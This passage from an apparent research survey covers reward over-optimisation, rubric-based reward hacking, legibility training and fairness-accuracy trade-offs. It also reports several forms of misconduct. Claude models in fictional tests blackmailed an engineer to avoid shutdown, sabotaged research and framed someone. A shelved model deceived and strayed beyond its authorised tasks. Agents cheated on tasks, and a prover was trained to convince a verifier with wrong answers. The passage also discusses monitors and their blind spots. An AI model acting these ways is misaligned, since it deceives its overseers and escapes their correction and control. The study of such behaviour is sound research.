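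The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original one. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$.

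If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the developer picks the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls to about 1.16 with 60,000. The researchers worked out the best-of-$n$ formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, so it is unlikely that they just fitted a curve to noise.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models barely did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not give a better gold score at the same distance from that model.

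The researchers can easily find the peak in this experiment because they can see the gold score. A developer who has only the proxy score sees it keep improving even after the gold score has peaked.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the average gain over the original model is at most

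$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The reason for the second limit is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

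With $p=0.01$ and no limit on $K$, a thousand comparisons could support a gain of up to 2.5 standard deviations, and a million could support 4.5. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 80%. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence allowed during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a thousandfold increase justifies about seven more units.

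Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Either way, returns to data diminish steeply. They used the gold model to find each best score, and they have not tested the formula with human preferences.

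### Rewards from written rubrics

Developers increasingly use rubrics instead of a single preference score. A rubric is a checklist for a particular prompt, such as "tells the parent when to call a doctor" or "mentions dehydration". A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. If $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is usually

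$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_is_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a special case of this formula, with one criterion and an exact check. Rubrics extend the method to tasks with no exact check. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can also help when an exact check exists, for example by penalising bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

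In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics, which are far easier to read than a reward model's single number, are also harder to game. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions against either a weak judge or a strong one, and used a panel of three leading models to check the judge's decisions.

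Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to count as met, and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, start of training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak judge, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong judge, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. The judge often gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, left a required point unstated, or merely touched on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

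Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without the panel, when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising until the end of training.

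This signal tracks the panel's rubric scores, so it is little use if the rubric itself leaves something out. That turned out to be a problem even with the strong judge. In medicine, when the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it compared overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, its ratings changed as follows:

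| Aspect of the answer | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. This is a measurable example of what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. A doctor can list the facts that a good answer mentions, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble. The trained model met more of the criteria for what to include, but slightly fewer of those for what to avoid or get right.

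Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would restore quality, so they have shown only a correlation. They also ran each training configuration just once.

### Why adding up points rewards padding

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem more to adding up points than to the criteria themselves. When a reward is a sum of points, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with easy extras. Correct advice about an emergency may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier for the model to produce.

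The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and evaluated it in two ways. Coverage is its score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
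| Trained on added-up criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the sum of the criteria scores, coverage rose by about five points, but appropriateness fell by more than half. The answers became four times as long. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Cutting the answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

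The problem was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Developers could run this check with few resources before they train on a reward.

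The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose ten criteria have equal weight, and six of them, including the emergency referral, form one group:

| | Criteria met | Added-up reward | Grouped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear referral, few extras | All 6 in the first group | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No referral, many extras | 5 of 6, and all 4 in the second group | 0.9 | 0.4 |

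Grouping reverses the ranking. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Credit from other groups can still offset a failed one, which may partly explain why appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's.

The harm also depended on the subject. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the rubric-trained model in writing and dialogue. In science they disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in about 90%.

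That disagreement is a reason for caution about this whole line of research, because the experiments usually measure "true" quality using another language model's scores, which are also a proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random error, where the bias might favour long or flattering answers. If the training judge and the evaluating judge share a bias, comparing their scores will not reveal it.

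Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. These methods may delay over-optimisation, but only faults that a person or program has found can be repaired.

### Teaching a model why an action is wrong

Safety training faces the same difficulty, because developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct harmful behaviour in its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

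The researchers generated thousands of scenarios similar to those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI did nothing wrong. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across the three kinds of test scenario only from 22% to 15%.

They then produced new examples by giving the model extra instructions to think about openness, rules and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The resulting examples still showed an AI behaving well, and now also discussing its reasons. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

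A third approach used conversations in which a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal. The AI only gives advice in these conversations, whereas in the test it has to act for itself.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
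| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows have about the same test result, but the models differed on a separate automated audit for a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the two models equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it reduces misconduct on the test without removing much of it elsewhere.

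Anthropic saw something similar in models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

The advice data needed good explanations as well as an unusual kind of training example to reduce misconduct substantially. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

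Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises. The model did not need the tools, but its test results improved faster, perhaps because the exercises had become more varied.

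These results are encouraging for goals that nobody can write down in full. A model that has learned why certain acts are forbidden may apply those reasons to cases the developer never considered, which a list of forbidden acts would not cover. The experiments do not show that the model uses these reasons internally. The reasons in the training data are explanations written for a reader, and they may differ from the calculations that determine the model's behaviour.

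Anthropic also studied its own models with its own tests and audits. Kutasov and colleagues accept that they may have missed situations where the models would do harm, and that the methods may work differently at other companies. They do not think this training would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

### Correct answers that people cannot check

Reasoning can become less readable even when the reward is exactly right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check.

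The researchers first rewarded the model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. People became slower and less accurate as the model's training continued, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

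Nothing had gone wrong with the test, which measured correct answers and got more of them. It simply gave no credit for clarity.

To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
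2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for incorrect ones that did.

Let $V'$ be how convincing the verifier found a solution, relative to the prover's other attempts in the same role. The most successful version of the prover's reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

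The helpful prover therefore lost a point even for a correct solution, unless that solution was more convincing than average. The incorrect solutions gave the verifier more difficult examples to train on in the next round, so it became harder to fool.

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and people became faster and better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

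Solutions written for a small language model, the verifier, also became easier for people to check, even though the researchers never trained on human judgements of clarity. Training became unstable when the verifier was far too small, and when it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes too easily, although they may also have chosen poor settings for those sizes.

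The experiment used problems with known answers, so it does not show whether the method would work for medical advice or policy. Legibility is also narrower than interpretability, because a person may be able to confirm that every step of a solution is valid without learning how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof for people to check, which might avoid the loss of accuracy. That would suit someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right, but an auditor would learn less about how the model reached it.

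### What safety training costs, and what safety scores measure

The legibility tax is the clearest case here of a desirable property that reduced performance. Other results suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on the training method. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the four-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, before training. It scored 62.6% after training on added-up criteria, the usual method, but 65.1% after training on grouped criteria. Grouping also gave better coverage and appropriateness, so much of the harm from adding up was avoidable. An eight-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing on MedQA with either method.

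Limiting how far training can change the model can also prevent the damage, but it sacrifices more. When the same researchers increased the penalty for moving away from the untrained model, appropriateness recovered only once the model had stopped learning. A developer who relied on this penalty would have to give up the benefits of training.

These models were learning to give medical advice, and avoiding harm was only part of the goal. The figures from *Teaching Claude Why* concern safety more directly, but they are rates of misconduct and don't measure whether the training made Claude worse at other work. To measure the trade-off between safety and ability, researchers need to test both in models that differ only in whether they received safety training.

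Such comparisons are hard to interpret if the safety test also measures ability. HealthBench, the source of the medical scores above, covers factual accuracy and communication as well as safety. Without any rubric training, the eight-billion-parameter model scored about 31 on it and the four-billion-parameter model about 26. The larger model also scored higher on all six other benchmarks, which covered writing, dialogue, science and medical knowledge, so its lead on HealthBench may reflect greater general ability rather than greater caution. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a company could easily present such a gain as progress on safety. Comparing models of similar general ability would make it easier to distinguish gains in safety from gains in ability.

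A model can also score well on safety by doing very little. The untrained model in the rubric experiments scored high on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the detailed rubrics required. A model that refused every request would never give dangerous advice, but it would not help patients.

Details that should be irrelevant can also affect the results. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model may then have continued the story as fiction, drawing on the badly behaved AIs in its original training text. Testing only one name would have given a misleading estimate of how the model behaves under others.

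## Evidence from systems in use

Hospitals, courts and AI companies have to decide whether to use a model even though nobody has a complete measure of its safety or fairness. Some of the best-known arguments about interpretability come from these decisions, including the decision whether to use pneumonia models that predicted well but could have endangered patients.

### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project's researchers considered them too risky to use on patients.

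The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

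Testing the models on held-out patients could not reveal this fault, because those patients had received the same care. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. On the hospital's records, a model that predicts a 5% risk has a mean squared error of 0.0475. A model that predicts 20%, the relevant risk when deciding whether to send someone home, has an error of 0.07. The more dangerous model scores better, and more data from the same hospitals would not change that.

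Whether the model is right therefore depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says such a model is correct for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in neural networks, such as training them without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

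This choice reduced accuracy. The project scored models by the probability that they ranked a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the difference was only about 0.02.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, and trained a GAM with ten pairs of features. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression, so it was probably about as accurate as the old neural network. Its asthma term showed the same false benefit, which an expert could remove by setting the term to zero.

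The GAM also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because those patients received care earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, reports that the 1990s rules missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The researchers believe the neural network had learned them. If it had, the original researchers were right to worry that the network had faults they had not found.

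The pneumonia case is the best real example of people noticing a problem that nobody had listed in advance, which Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument requires. It differs from the experiment with New York flats, in which seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Those participants were lay people pricing one flat at a time, while the pneumonia researchers examined the model itself and could check it against their medical knowledge.

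However, the asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, and a false pattern that matched their expectations might have gone unnoticed. Some patterns are visible but hard to judge. The GAM's risk estimate jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected retirement, different treatment of very old patients or an error in the model. Removing the asthma term may also leave some of the problem in place, since related features such as wheezing could carry part of the same pattern.

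The case has no comparison group. The hospitals never used the neural network, so nobody knows how many patients it would have harmed. The case is also famous because someone found the fault. If experts approved a readable model and missed a dangerous pattern in it, there would be no such case to report, so cases like this cannot show how often inspection works.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. Courts across the United States have used it in decisions about bail and sentencing. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend:

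| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been flagged as high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that it was unbiased because its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy judges, but that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals would see it very differently.

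The impossibility theorems explain how both sides could be right about the figures. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Given how inaccurate the tool is, most of the gap therefore follows from the difference in recorded reoffending.

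*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake with a cutoff date had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's COMPAS dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### Three rules instead of 137 inputs

COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with 137 variables, and its exact formula is secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a model this complicated was necessary. Their program finds provably optimal short lists of rules, much as other programs do for sparse trees. One of the lists predicts that a defendant will reoffend if he or she is:

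- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three previous offences; or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The list predicts that everyone else will not reoffend. On held-out defendants, lists like this were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, a difference well within the variation between test sets.

Neither result is impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 54% of the time. The rule lists also had an advantage because they were trained on records from the same county, and the test reduced the ten COMPAS scores to a yes or no. The extra complexity and secrecy of COMPAS did not measurably improve accuracy on this task, but three rules might not work as well in other places or for decisions that need finer distinctions.

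The readable rules were also no fairer by ProPublica's measure. Although they did not use race, their error rates differed between Black and white defendants by about as much as those of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). A transparent model can therefore still have a discriminatory effect, but anyone can see which facts produce the gap and argue about whether a court should use them.

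Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that transparency should come before any statistical definition of fairness. A defendant whose COMPAS score rests on a typing error cannot check the calculation. Rudin and her colleagues found people with long criminal histories and low scores, but could not tell whether the low scores were mistakes.

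Secrecy also makes it hard to settle arguments about bias. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, criminal history and other factors. Its published regression grouped ages into three broad bands, so it may have adjusted poorly for age. Rudin and colleagues argue that the result is unreliable, but they mistakenly say that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. They found that the actual scores seem to follow a curve with age, contrary to the tool's documentation. Their reconstruction of the scores rests on assumptions about inputs they could not see, and only the company can check those assumptions.

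### How much accuracy fairness costs public programmes

The COMPAS dispute was about which fairness measure to use. An agency that has chosen a measure also needs to know how much accuracy it will lose by meeting that measure. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines this question in four settings where there was not enough help for everyone.

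Three of the four cases were projects with public agencies. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, wanted to inspect the most dangerous housing first, and El Salvador wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data on American teachers' requests for classroom funding.

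The researchers measured accuracy by precision (also called positive predictive value), the share of selected cases that needed help, and fairness by recall, the share of cases in need that the programme reached. Before any adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in the Kansas project, and the gaps elsewhere were as large as 250%. The researchers then set a different score threshold for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number of places the same. On later data, the adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

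An example shows how the cost can be so small. Suppose a programme has 500 places and two groups with 500 people in need in each:

| | Reached in group A | Reached in group B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list (300 places for A, 200 for B) | 150 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 places moved to B, half of the new people in need | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| 50 places moved to B, 40% of the new people in need | 125 | 120 | 49% |

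The loss of precision depends only on the people near the threshold. If those who gain a place are almost as likely to need help as those who lose one, precision hardly changes. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that this is common when places are scarce, because people just below the threshold still have high scores. They expect larger losses when a programme has more places, or when its data predict need much less accurately in one group.

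These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems because the researchers equalised only recall, so precision and false positive rates could still differ between groups. Such differences may be acceptable in a programme that offers help, but less so when a flag leads to punishment.

The four settings are also a selected sample, since three came from the researchers' own work with agencies that had helped to define the fairness goal. The comparisons of fairness and accuracy used past records instead of results from running the programmes both ways.

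### Newer evidence for and against

In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), Smith, Harvey and colleagues found that accuracy and fairness usually improve together in American property tax. They used 26 million sales from about 95% of US counties. Tax offices estimate what each home is worth, often from little data, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. If an office values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, a 1% tax takes 1.5% of the cheaper home's real value but only 0.9% of the more expensive one's.

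Better data make estimates of property values vary more, which makes them more accurate and the tax more proportional. When Smith and colleagues added information about each property to simulated models, accuracy improved in most cases, and fairness improved with it more than 99% of the time. Adding public census data would improve both in hundreds of counties.

This does not prove that the best possible model would involve no trade-off, because current assessments are poor enough to improve in both respects. Also, fairness here means that tax is proportional to value, so a perfectly accurate model would be fair.

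In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models, although researchers have repeatedly found them more accurate than other methods. About one in four offices cited the difficulty of explaining predictions to taxpayers as an obstacle. The survey was not representative, but it suggests that a demand for explanations can delay improvements in both accuracy and fairness.

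*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) is the clearest evidence against the claim that fairness can be improved with little loss of accuracy. Narla took datasets from lending, healthcare, education and other fields and applied a standard tool that sets a separate threshold for each group. Accuracy fell by between almost nothing and 15.9 percentage points. The tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in only 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been large, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been very small.

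The difference from Rodolfa and colleagues' results may come partly from the method. Narla equalised selection rates or both error rates, which can require much larger changes than equalising recall. The tool also chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the positive and negative classes. When one class is rare, this choice alone can reduce ordinary accuracy. All five failures in the high-disparity cases reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on separate data. The safest conclusion is that the accuracy lost by making a system fairer depends on the criterion, the method and the data, so an agency has to measure the loss for its own system.

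### Do conflicting measures mean conflicting values?

Even a large measured loss may not mean that people have to give up one value for another. Fazelpour gives three reasons for this.

A measure may not capture the value it is meant to represent. Some healthcare systems have used patients' past spending to estimate how much care they need. This understated the needs of Black patients, whose spending was lower partly because of injustice. Making such a model fairer could make it worse at predicting spending but better at finding sick people. The pneumonia case is similar, because correcting the asthma term would lower the model's score on past records but make it safer to use.

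People may also use the model together with their own judgement. Suppose a black box is right 92% of the time and doctors cannot tell when it is wrong. If a readable model is right 90% of the time but doctors correct 40% of its errors without adding new ones, the final decisions are right 94% of the time. Whether doctors would correct that many errors would have to be tested.

Finally, a model's effects change over time. An update that raises average accuracy can introduce mistakes in cases where users had learned to rely on the model. Fairness rules can also cause harm over time. If a lender equalises approval rates between groups by lending to people who cannot repay, their defaults can damage their credit records and widen the original inequality.

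Fazelpour's argument shows that people need to examine how a model's designers chose its labels and how others will use its output before deciding that a sacrifice is unavoidable. He does not deny that values can conflict, and his argument does not show that they agree in any particular case. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, similarly argue that some choices between accuracy and interpretability need no moral judgement, because one model may be better once the purpose is specific enough.

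### Legal duties without a score

Lawmakers have required transparency and non-discrimination without defining either as a single number. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. People affected by certain decisions can also ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date for high-risk systems.

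In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. A lender that uses a GAM can find those reasons in the terms that lowered the applicant's score most, while one that uses a black-box model has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which may not match what the model did.

Regulators use some numerical measures of discrimination. Under a US guideline on employment, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 40% of one group's applicants and 30% of another's, the ratio is 75%, which is below the threshold. Narla notes that the credit law does not adopt this rule.

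Such a number is usually only the start of a legal argument. Fazelpour explains that in US cases about practices with unequal effects, the central question is whether the practice serves a legitimate aim that other means could not adequately achieve. If a company defends a model by saying that a fairer one would be less accurate, the court has to consider whether that accuracy measures something the business needs, and whether the company looked for alternatives.

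### How AI laboratories decide without a complete measure

AI companies face a similar problem when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

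A company can make this decision without an overall safety score, because one serious failure may be enough to stop a release. Passing every test is weaker evidence, since the tests cannot cover every situation. As with the pneumonia networks, the shelved model was not put into use, so nobody can know how much harm the decision prevented.

Some parts of safety are easier to measure. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Differences this large can help people choose a model. But publishing the rates gives developers a reason to train on similar scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* found that such training can nearly eliminate misconduct on a test without removing it elsewhere.

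Looking inside the model could help find what the tests miss. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though its researchers do not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An unreliable monitor can still be useful as an extra check. If it catches half of all failures, including half of those other checks miss, adding it halves the number that get through, whereas a company that relied on it alone would miss half of all failures.

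*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers should trust a claim about a model's inner workings only if a test could prove it wrong, other researchers can reproduce it, and it predicts behaviour in new situations. Many current claims fail to meet these standards. In one example the paper cites, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature associated with refusing requests in chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. A monitor that depended on it could work well in chat and fail without warning when the model read a web page.
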